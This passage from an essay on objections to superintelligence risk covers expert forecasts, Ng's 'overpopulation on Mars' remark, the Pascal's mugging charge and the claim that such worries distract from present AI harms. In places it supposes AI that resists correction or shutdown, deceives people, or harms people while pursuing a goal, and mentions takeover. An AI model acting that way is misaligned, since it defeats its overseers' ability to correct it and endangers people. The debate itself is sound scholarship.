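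Neither survey tested whether AI researchers can forecast, and a perfect response rate would not have fixed that. Designing a good algorithm is a different skill from predicting when other people will design better ones. Brooks cites an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI made since 1950. Experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and both groups tended to predict that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Brooks concluded that everybody was guessing, which would make his own estimate of centuries a guess too. Müller and Bostrom said that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts and had not obtained well-founded predictions.

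### Rutherford and the chain reaction

Dafoe and Russell's best-known example of a bad forecast is Ernest Rutherford's. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, and the first reactor ran in 1942.

Rutherford's mistake shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about his own field, and that one idea can bring a distant technology much closer. It does not show that such ideas usually arrive when experts doubt them, because people remember his remark for how quickly Szilard proved it wrong and rarely record the dismissals that turned out to be correct.

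Many predictions about AI have failed in the other direction, by being too early. Müller and Bostrom write that soon after the field began in the 1950s, its founders were promising human-level machines within a few decades. They also cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. Seventeen per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence in twenty years, around the early 1990s. Rutherford's error and Michie's poll are both reasons to spread probability over a wide range of dates. Some of it then falls on early dates, which is enough to make early preparation worth considering.

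### Where forecasts stand now

In Nautilus, Ord cited a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers who on average gave an even chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Researchers who answered a similar question gave 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. But when the 2023 respondents were asked when machines would have an even chance of being able to take over every occupation, they gave 2116, although a machine that outdoes people at every task should be able to do every job. Small changes in wording can evidently move such forecasts by decades.

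The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel that partly meets the objection about expertise, because it includes superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, alongside AI experts. The institute questioned them in April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

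- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances for each date by 80% gives, very roughly, a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would require more, since a machine could beat most professionals without greatly exceeding the best of them.

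The panel also made a forecast that is easier to test. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates the longest software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR had already estimated 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. The forecasters seem to have been too cautious about the coming months, though this is weak evidence about 2050.

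Judging by these forecasts, Brooks's estimate of centuries is well outside the middle of expert opinion. They give less support to people who think superintelligence is imminent. A panellist who expects AGI in 2052 could still choose "more than 25 years" in a poll like Etzioni's.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted version of the objection. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from early 2015, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might settle Mars in a few hundred years and die there of pollution, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now."

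Ng made the claim about useful work because he thought that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs, for example, had been trained on far more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime and were still much worse than human translators. Language models still need far more text than a child does, but they now translate well.

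*The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Andrew Ng told a conference that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) quotes him saying much the same. But there may be good reason to worry about a problem that nobody yet knows how to work on.

Mars would also fill up slowly. Its settlers could count their population every year, and each new arrival would make things only slightly worse, so they could wait for signs of trouble before acting. Waiting is more dangerous with a machine that resists correction, because the first clear sign might come too late.

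*New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises a later article of his, *How to know if AI is about to destroy civilization*, which compares the early signs to canaries in a coal mine. Etzioni named AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of Turing's test, such as sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to. At least some of these signs seem to be appearing. Language models now handle such sentences well and give medical advice. Brooks reports that driverless taxis were operating in five major American cities in 2025, though remote staff still help them when they get stuck.

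The claim that nobody can do useful work yet has weakened the most of the three. Ng could fairly say in 2015 that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Researchers can now test whether real models deceive people or resist being shut down, and can try to train them not to. This work is useful however far off superintelligence is. The claim that superintelligence is far off has weakened less, because the middle forecasts are still decades away. Progress has done little to weaken the claim that it is impossible, since a sceptic can always say that the last step cannot be taken.

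Brooks expects something else to replace today's neural networks. If he is right, methods for inspecting those networks might be of little use to people overseeing a superintelligence, and Ng's objection would regain some of its force. But Brooks compares this change to the one from aircraft to rockets, and he concedes that the two have some technology in common.

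## The charge of Pascal's mugging

Some people argue that preventing an AI catastrophe should come first even if one is very unlikely, because so many lives are at stake. Critics call this reasoning Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to live as a believer.

The reasoning relies on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives saved.

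### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in an October 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows stand for repeated powers, and even 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes more than seven trillion layers high. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but he can make the number enormously larger by adding one more arrow, and Yudkowsky argued that the probability that he is telling the truth need not shrink nearly as fast.

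One reader answered that paying might be as likely to kill people as refusing, so the two possibilities would cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance, and that with numbers this large, even a slight imbalance is enough to favor paying.

Yudkowsky did not recommend paying. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality, and that he had no satisfactory solution. He worried that a machine that strictly maximised expected value might let a threat a person would laugh at override everything else in its calculations.

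In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the puzzle into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a magical reward in exchange for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger therefore promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which makes the offer worth 100 expected days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics, and he can't blame the paradoxes of infinity because the mugger's powers are finite, so he hands over the wallet.

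### Teardrops and wizards

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated how many minds could exist if civilisation spread through space. He wrote that if "a single teardrop of joy" represented the happiness of each life, the tears could fill the Earth's oceans every second for "a hundred billion billion millennia". Cegłowski, a web developer, quoted the passage in a 2016 talk under the heading "Grandiosity" and called it "a heavy thing to lay on the shoulders of a twenty year old developer".

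"Enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities are the hallmark of AI alarmism," Cegłowski said. He thought anyone who accepted such calculations would find it irrational to work on malaria, war or anything else. He recalled that people under communism had heard similar promises of future happiness as an excuse for present shortages.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* concedes that we should be surprised to be living at a pivotal time, but argues that enough evidence could overcome that surprise, because pivotal times have happened before. This defends the size of the stakes but does not address the tiny probabilities. However, Bostrom's teardrop passage does not involve a tiny probability. He multiplied tiny probabilities by enormous stakes in a separate paper on existential risk.

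The journalist Dylan Matthews quoted the paper in his Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He had attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and several told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with AI risk. Bostrom starts with an estimate of 10⁵² possible future lives and gives it only a 1% chance of being right. He concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰.

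On those figures the product is 10³⁰ lives, so Bostrom understated it by a factor of ten billion. An error that large would ruin most calculations, but it doesn't change the conclusion of this one, which is a good reason to distrust the method.

Matthews's best example, reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), is a wizard who offers to save humanity from extinction with a ten-dollar spell. Someone who accepted Bostrom's calculation would have to pay him. Matthews concluded that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything".

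He also complained that people invent the probabilities. Giving $1,000 to MIRI might reduce the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ expected lives, or by a number with more than sixty zeros after the decimal point, which would save almost none. Matthews did not believe anyone could tell which figure was right.

Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that the smaller number, which he read as 10⁻⁶⁶, was absurd. He imagined a researcher who wins the lottery twice in a row and is then about to switch on a dangerous AI, but is carried off by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. This all happens on the day of a tied presidential election between Trump and Sanders. He estimated the probability of this scenario at ten times 10⁻⁶⁶.

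Alexander was right that assigning such a small probability expresses extraordinary confidence, not ignorance. But a mugger exploits people's reluctance to use very small probabilities. If nobody may give his story a probability below 10⁻²⁰, he only has to promise to save more than 10²⁰ lives for the expected number saved to exceed one.

Alexander also said that the AI risk movement did not depend on the argument or use it very often. But Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met relied mainly on the claim, which he rejected, that "even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity" (Karnofsky, 2016).

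### Three small numbers

Evans (2015), in *The Great AI Swindle*, made the same charge and mentioned "a small chance of unfriendly AI, or a small chance of preventing it" as though either would do. At least three probabilities are involved, and people often confuse them:

- the chance of a catastrophe if nobody does anything more to prevent it
- the share of that chance that everybody's efforts together could remove
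- the difference that one person or donor makes.

Ryan Carey's reply to Matthews, *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, argued that people who are unsure about AI should put their guesses nearer to 50% than to 10⁻⁵⁰. This is reasonable advice about whether superintelligence is possible. But as a commenter pointed out, Matthews was discussing the chance that a $1,000 donation would save the world, which nobody thinks is close to 50%.

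A high risk of catastrophe does not rule out a Pascal's mugging. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* describes a case in which God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger offers to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should still keep the wallet because he almost certainly can't affect the coin. A commenter added that the debate is usually about what society should do, and society may be able to reduce the risk a great deal even if most individuals can't.

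Two invented cases show what makes an argument a Pascal's mugging. In one, a research programme cuts the risk of human extinction from 10% to 9.99%. In the other, a wizard has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of saving an enormous future population.

| | Research programme | Wizard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of making the difference | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Lives at stake | 8 billion, all alive now | 10⁴⁰, nearly all in the future |
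| Expected lives saved | 800,000 | 10²⁰ |
| Expected lives saved, counting only people alive now | 800,000 | Less than a billionth of one life |

Only the wizard's case is a mugging. The wizard's argument fails if we ignore people not yet born, while the research programme is worth funding even then, though it has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a difference. If the programme cost a billion dollars and every dollar did equal good, a $1,000 donation would save 0.8 lives in expectation, which a donor can compare with what other charities achieve.

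Believers in AI risk usually claim probabilities more like the programme's. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, imagined someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within a century and thinks that five researchers could, over their careers, raise the chance of making it safe by 0.3 percentage points. Together they would have a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or about 1 in 17,000 each, compared with 1 in 10 quadrillion for Pascal's mugger.

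Wiblin has also compared this work to political campaigning. In a passage Carey quotes, Wiblin puts the chance that one volunteer changes the result of an American presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People may think campaigning is a waste of time, but nobody rejects it as a Pascal's mugging.

The comparison is fair about size, but a campaigner knows which candidate an extra vote will help. Matthews worried that safety research might speed up dangerous AI. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, the programmer Bram Cohen went further and said that stories with opposite conclusions were equally plausible. If a project had a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 11,000 chance of causing one, the risk would cancel about nine-tenths of the expected benefit.

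### When the large number is a guess

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses the charge of mugging because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". So the charge, as Cegłowski and Evans made it, does not apply to Ord's argument.

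But Ord's figure is a judgement, and nobody has measured the risk. If the evidence cannot distinguish a risk of one in ten from one in a billion, an argument that uses "one in ten" is still a Pascal's mugging, and it looks sensible only because the evidence does not support the number it uses. Pointing to large probabilities does not answer this version of the charge, because those probabilities are in doubt.

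*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that rough probabilities are unavoidable. The engineers who warned NASA before the Challenger disaster had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and officials still had to decide whether to launch the space shuttle, with or without an estimate of the risk. The example shows that we sometimes have to act on guesses, but not that any particular guess is good.

Ord had earlier examined how far to trust such estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. A full estimate also has to include the chance that the argument is flawed:

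P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts a risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it contains a mistake, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure. Ord and colleagues used the safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case.

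The same formula reduces a large estimate much less. If an argument puts the risk from AI at 10%, and a reader thinks it only half likely to be sound and would otherwise put the risk at 1 in 1,000, the reader's overall estimate is still about 5%. To reach a figure like 10⁻²⁰, the reader would have to be almost perfectly certain that every argument for the risk fails. But the same reasoning helps the mugger, who reminds Pascal that "we are all fallible".

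The better distinction between Ord and the mugger is that new evidence could change Ord's conclusion. If we learned that the risk was one in a million instead of 10%, the research programme would save 8 expected lives instead of 800,000, and a billion dollars would be far too much to spend on it. But even if the wizard's chance of delivering turned out to be a billion times smaller, he would still offer 10¹¹ expected lives, more than the population of the Earth.

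Häggström, who defends the argument for existential risk, insists he is not making a Pascal's wager. But in the same passage he treats the argument as successful if it leaves a risk above zero. The mugger can meet that standard too, so we need some idea of how large the risk is to decide what to do.

### Can we ignore tiny probabilities?

Seat belts show why it is difficult to solve Pascal's mugging by treating any probability below some threshold as zero. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* puts the chance of a serious crash on a short drive at around one in a hundred million. Someone with forty years to live has about 1.3 billion seconds to lose, so a belt that always saved them would gain them 13 seconds per journey on average, while fastening it takes perhaps two seconds.

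A driver who ignored every chance below one in a million would never take precautions against a crash. But over 50,000 journeys, the chance of a crash adds up to about 1 in 2,000, well above the threshold. The rule gives opposite answers depending on whether the driver considers one journey or a lifetime of journeys. The same problem arises with many small contributions to a common cause.

Another solution is to cap value, so that no promise, however large, is worth more than a certain amount. Bostrom ruled this out by having Pascal say that his scale of value had no upper limit. A cap would protect Pascal, but it implies that once enough people are flourishing, saving another billion lives hardly matters.

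*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a different rule, stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if its chance of reaching any given level of value is never lower than the other's, and is higher for at least one level. In its simplest form, the rule would not require Pascal to pay, because neither option dominates. Paying gives him a better chance of a quadrillion happy days, but keeping his wallet gives him a better chance of at least one happy day. The paper treats preferring the mugger's long shot as optional at best.

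In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story by adding a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his expected value calculations. This advice is sensible whenever people compare rough estimates, because the option that looks best is often the one they have overestimated most.

Rejecting the mugger's claims of magic would not solve the problem. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) describes a mugger who tries to get Pascal to buy him a pint by appealing to research on existential risk and the minute chance that an everyday action might affect humanity's long-term future. If maximizing expected value obliges Pascal to buy the drink, the fault lies in applying that rule to such tiny chances, even when the facts are plausible.

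### How many future lives?

Critics can also question the enormous number. Bostrom made a more cautious estimate, quoted in Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, that left out space travel and software minds and still put the potential loss at more than 10¹⁶ lives. That is about the total if Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years and each person lives for a century. On this estimate, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

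*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024) argues that such estimates are far too high. One of the three mistakes it identifies is confusing the risk over humanity's whole future with the risk in a particular period. To have even one chance in 100 million of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need an average risk below about two in a million per century. A project that makes only this century safer does not lower the average that far.

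A second mistake is to ignore the background risk of extinction from other causes. If humanity had a 20% chance of dying out in every century, surviving this one would bring only about four more on average. At ten billion lives a century, that is 40 billion lives, a tiny fraction of 10¹⁶. The third mistake is to ignore how populations change. Future people may choose to have few children even if the planet could support many more people.

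In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) disagrees that these corrections seriously weaken the case. One possible defence is that the danger may be temporary. If there is a 1% chance that the risk will soon fall almost to nothing and stay there for a billion years, the expected future again contains about 10¹⁴ lives. But the calculation depends on that 1%, which is another guess. This dispute doesn't affect the research programme, because its 800,000 expected lives all belong to people already alive.

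## The charge of distraction from present harms

Several critics of the superintelligence books think that spending money on preventing a future catastrophe leaves less to help people whom AI already harms, for instance through biased decisions, surveillance and concentrated power.

1. Attention, money and talent are limited.
2. Talk of superintelligence takes some of them away from AI's present harms.
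3. Those harms are certain, and people could reduce them now.
4. So talk of superintelligence does damage, even if the risk is real.

The second line is a claim about cause and effect, which evidence could refute. The conclusion follows if "damage" means only that somebody loses something. But critics usually also mean that people should talk about superintelligence less, and whether they should depends on what the talk achieves. If ten researchers stop studying biased software to work on controlling superintelligence, the move is worthwhile if they would do more good in the new job. Critics therefore need to consider how large the risk is.

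### Courts, hospitals and drains

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made this charge in the New York Times in June 2016. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, quotes her complaint that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this hand-wringing "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", citing mainly discrimination.

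That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) developed the argument in Nature and cited Bostrom's book as an example of the thought experiments that had dominated public debate. They reported that software judges used to predict reoffending was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones. Another program predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The program was trained on the hospital's records, in which these patients rarely appeared as needing further care because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care.

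Crawford and Calo wanted governments, foundations and companies to pay for research on how AI systems affect the people around them. Their examples make a good case for that research, but they don't show that concern about superintelligence had kept it from being done. Crawford and Calo noted that even many researchers who rejected the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence supported putting relatively untested systems into social institutions, and fear of superintelligence could hardly have distracted those researchers.

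Near the end of his 2016 talk, Cegłowski quoted a line he credited to John Rich, that if everyone is busy thinking about the infinite and nobody repairs the drains, many people will die of cholera. He thought the pressing questions about machine learning were how people could use it to exploit others and how they might carelessly build immoral behaviour into automated systems. He imagined the scientists at the first atomic test worrying so much about igniting the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons. But by his own account, the real scientists did check whether the atmosphere would burn. This did not stop others on the bomb project, such as Leo Szilard in Chicago, from campaigning over how the government should use the weapon.

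Cegłowski also suggested that belief in superintelligence could worsen a present harm, surveillance. If people think the way to build AI is to feed it more data, they have a reason to collect as much as they can and keep all of it. This complaint differs from the charge of distraction because it would apply even if attention were unlimited. It is hard to know how much the belief matters, though, because advertising already gives companies a reason to collect personal data.

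Neil Lawrence thought data was a major omission from *Superintelligence*. Recent advances in AI had depended on huge quantities of it, much of it personal, and a machine with enough data could predict what people would do without being very intelligent. He recommended reforming the rules on data to control how AI develops, and was surprised that Bostrom had not considered this. He feared that images of Armageddon would distract people from problems that were already urgent. But his proposal might also appeal to people who share Bostrom's worries, since developers also need data to train more powerful systems.

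Superintelligence might attract more than its share of attention partly because it makes a good story. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom's and Tegmark's books had "wonderful stories" that made the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk did not necessarily lie there.

### Crowding out and drawing in

Matthew Gray, who replied to Cegłowski for MIRI, thought attention to one kind of danger would "probably help draw more attention to other, related kinds of danger", but he gave no evidence for this. He also argued that if the long-term dangers turn out to be easy to avert, people lose very little by starting early. That assumes the early work takes nothing valuable from elsewhere, which Cegłowski disputed.

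Talk of superintelligence could divert resources from work on present harms, but it could also attract new resources to that work. Suppose it raises $10 million for safety research, $2 million of which would otherwise have paid for studies of biased software. Those studies would gain $1 million overall if the publicity also brought them $3 million from new donors, but they would lose $1 million overall if it brought only $1 million.

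The result also depends on what the donors would otherwise have done. Baum, who directs research on global catastrophes, points out that many people worry about superintelligence because they care about humanity's long-term future. For them it competes mainly with other threats to that future, such as nuclear war and global warming. If they lost interest in superintelligence, they might still give nothing to people treated unfairly by sentencing software. Baum admits that this outlook can seem harsh, and finds it ironic that a belief in the equal value of all lives can lead people both to oppose racial bias and to neglect it in favour of future generations.

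### A test with newspaper headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about present harms. The experiments were run in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

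In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, that presented AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how large the impact would be. Only the June experiment asked for all three ratings.

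The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have been lower than the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in June |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
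| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, the usual 5% standard would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted for this. After the adjustment, only February's increase in capability was clearly significant. That increase gives Gray's reply a little support, although the evidence for it was weaker in June.

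The fall in perceived impact in May is the best evidence of distraction in the data. It only just missed significance after the adjustment, but it did not recur in June. The published figures imply a 95% range for the June effect of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as May's. In June, participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

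Hoes and Gilardi's results cast doubt on the claim that alarming news stories stop the public from caring about present harms. But their experiments did not test budgets or legislation, where time or money given to one danger is unavailable for another. Participants could rate every danger highly. The February and May experiments also asked them to rank outcomes, which comes closer to forcing a choice, but the published article concentrates on the ratings. Reading five headlines once may affect people differently from years of coverage.

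*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, draws a similar distinction. It accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether distraction affects funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure harms that researchers have already documented.

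### Laws and budgets

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the charge as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- It leads AI companies to steer public debate towards future risks.
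- It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.

The charge also rests on the premise that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported but allow that there may be some distraction. They have an interest in the question, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded.

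They accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But they think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT both impressed investors and made more people worry about existential risk. This is plausible, but it complicates the defence against the charge of distraction. If ChatGPT increased interest in everything to do with AI, present harms could have received more attention than before but less than they would have without the talk of extinction.

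The evidence on funding has the same problem. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of publicity about extinction, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The publicity had not ended the League's funding, but nobody knows how much Ford would have given if the public had never heard of existential risk.

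Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive, and worried about burdening the state's AI companies. If concern about catastrophic risks were distracting politicians from present harms, one would expect the opposite, though a single governor's decisions cannot settle the matter.

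The charge applies better to Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one concerned effects on democracy, human rights and equality. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, just as climate summits give global warming priority over habitat loss. This is only partly convincing, because companies sell the same biased software in many countries, which makes bias a global problem too.

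Other British politicians resisted the summit's priorities. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The article adds that rich countries tend to decide which fears come first, while misinformation was harming places such as Kenya before language models arrived.

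Specialists' concerns also seem to be spread across several dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks. Centralised power followed at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. The question covered only five years, so it probably understates concern about superintelligence.

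Nearly all this evidence comes from 2021 or later, so it cannot show whether Crawford was right in 2016. AI ethics was a smaller field then, and a few million dollars might have made more difference to it.

### Who benefits?

Some critics think the distraction is deliberate. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2023) accused AI companies of using the idea of existential risk to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". A company might well prefer rules for machines that do not exist yet to rules for the products it sells now. Thorstad, who doubts much of the case for existential risk, has argued that companies use the subject to look responsible and politicians use it to cover their failure to deal with current problems.

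Swoboda and colleagues answer that executives in dangerous industries have usually played down the risks, as tobacco companies did, and that telling the public your product might kill everyone is a risky way to avoid regulation. They also note that academics, politicians and others with no stake in AI companies signed the best-known statement on extinction risk from AI.

Executives have also made the charge of distraction. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta also had an interest in this view, since rules for the most powerful models could have applied to its own. If a company's interest is a reason to distrust talk of extinction, it is also a reason to distrust some people who call that talk a distraction. But neither interest is evidence of whether present harms have lost money or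 attention.

### Flood defences and emissions

Climate policy involves a similar choice. A coastal city with a fixed budget can spend money on a sea wall, which protects its residents from flooding, or on cutting emissions, which mostly helps people later and elsewhere. But few people would call emissions cuts a distraction from flooding, because they accept that both problems are real and argue instead about how to divide the money.

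Calling superintelligence a distraction implies that it deserves less attention than it gets, not only that it uses up resources. Many critics say this because they think superintelligence is unlikely or far off. If they are right, diverting even a modest amount of attention or resources from present harms is a waste, but if Bostrom is right, diverting some may be worthwhile.

The comparison with climate change is imperfect because emissions contribute to both present and future floods. Scientists can also measure the warming as it happens, whereas nobody can measure progress towards a superintelligent takeover in that way. Climate change also gives some reason to fear that present concerns will distract from future harms. Baum cites research that attributes the low priority of climate change partly to most of its harm lying in the future, and notes that worries about economic growth often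 get more attention. The same bias might lead people to neglect superintelligence once the publicity fades.

### Working on both

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue against dividing the subject into two camps, because the problems are connected in many ways. For example, the makers of the pneumonia program wanted it to identify patients who were safe to send home, but it learned to identify patients whose records showed no need for further care. Russell warns about the same kind of gap between what people want and what they tell a machine to achieve. Christian's *The Alignment Problem* begins from some of the same cases as the critics. The charge of distraction is therefore weaker against Russell and Christian than against Bostrom, who says little about systems already in use.

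Baum (2016) compares a military drone that kills civilians as well as its targets with a superintelligence that trades on the stock market and attacks people to improve its results. Both machines cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a goal, and preventing such side effects is an unsolved technical problem. He thinks the more important division is between researchers who care how AI affects society and those who want to build it for its own sake. If he is right, critics like Crawford and authors like Russell are competing for a small share of the field's attention when they could be trying to enlarge it.

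Some policies could also serve both groups. An essay in Time recommends independent audits of AI companies, since audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day reveal a system escaping human control. *Bridging the gap* proposes borrowing the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Present harms may even increase the risk of extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that they could aggravate other threats to humanity, for example if AI-spread misinformation stopped a country from responding to a pandemic.

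Cooperation will not remove every disagreement. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that they take long-term risks seriously but think extreme positions about superintelligence undermine AI governance. Policies can also conflict. Swoboda and colleagues note that removing biased material from training data may help people now but do little to prevent a catastrophe. Letting only a few licensed companies train the most powerful models might make a catastrophe less likely but would also give those companies more power.

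## Cegłowski's talk and the case for judging believers from outside

Most of the objections so far concern the argument for worrying about superintelligence, or what to do about it. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, entrepreneur and critic of Silicon Valley, also objected to how the worry affects people who hold it. He gave his talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People" on 29 October 2016 at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference in Croatia. He spent part of it disputing Bostrom's reasoning and the rest arguing that even listeners who find that reasoning convincing should hesitate to accept it.

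Cegłowski began with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic bomb test could set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and release energy, which might set off more fusion. The physicists calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory, and they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions well. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence. The example also fits awkwardly with the rest of the talk, because the physicists settled an outlandish question by working through it rather than by considering what sort of person would raise it.

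### Six premises and a joke

Cegłowski set out six premises that he thought Bostrom needed:

- Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
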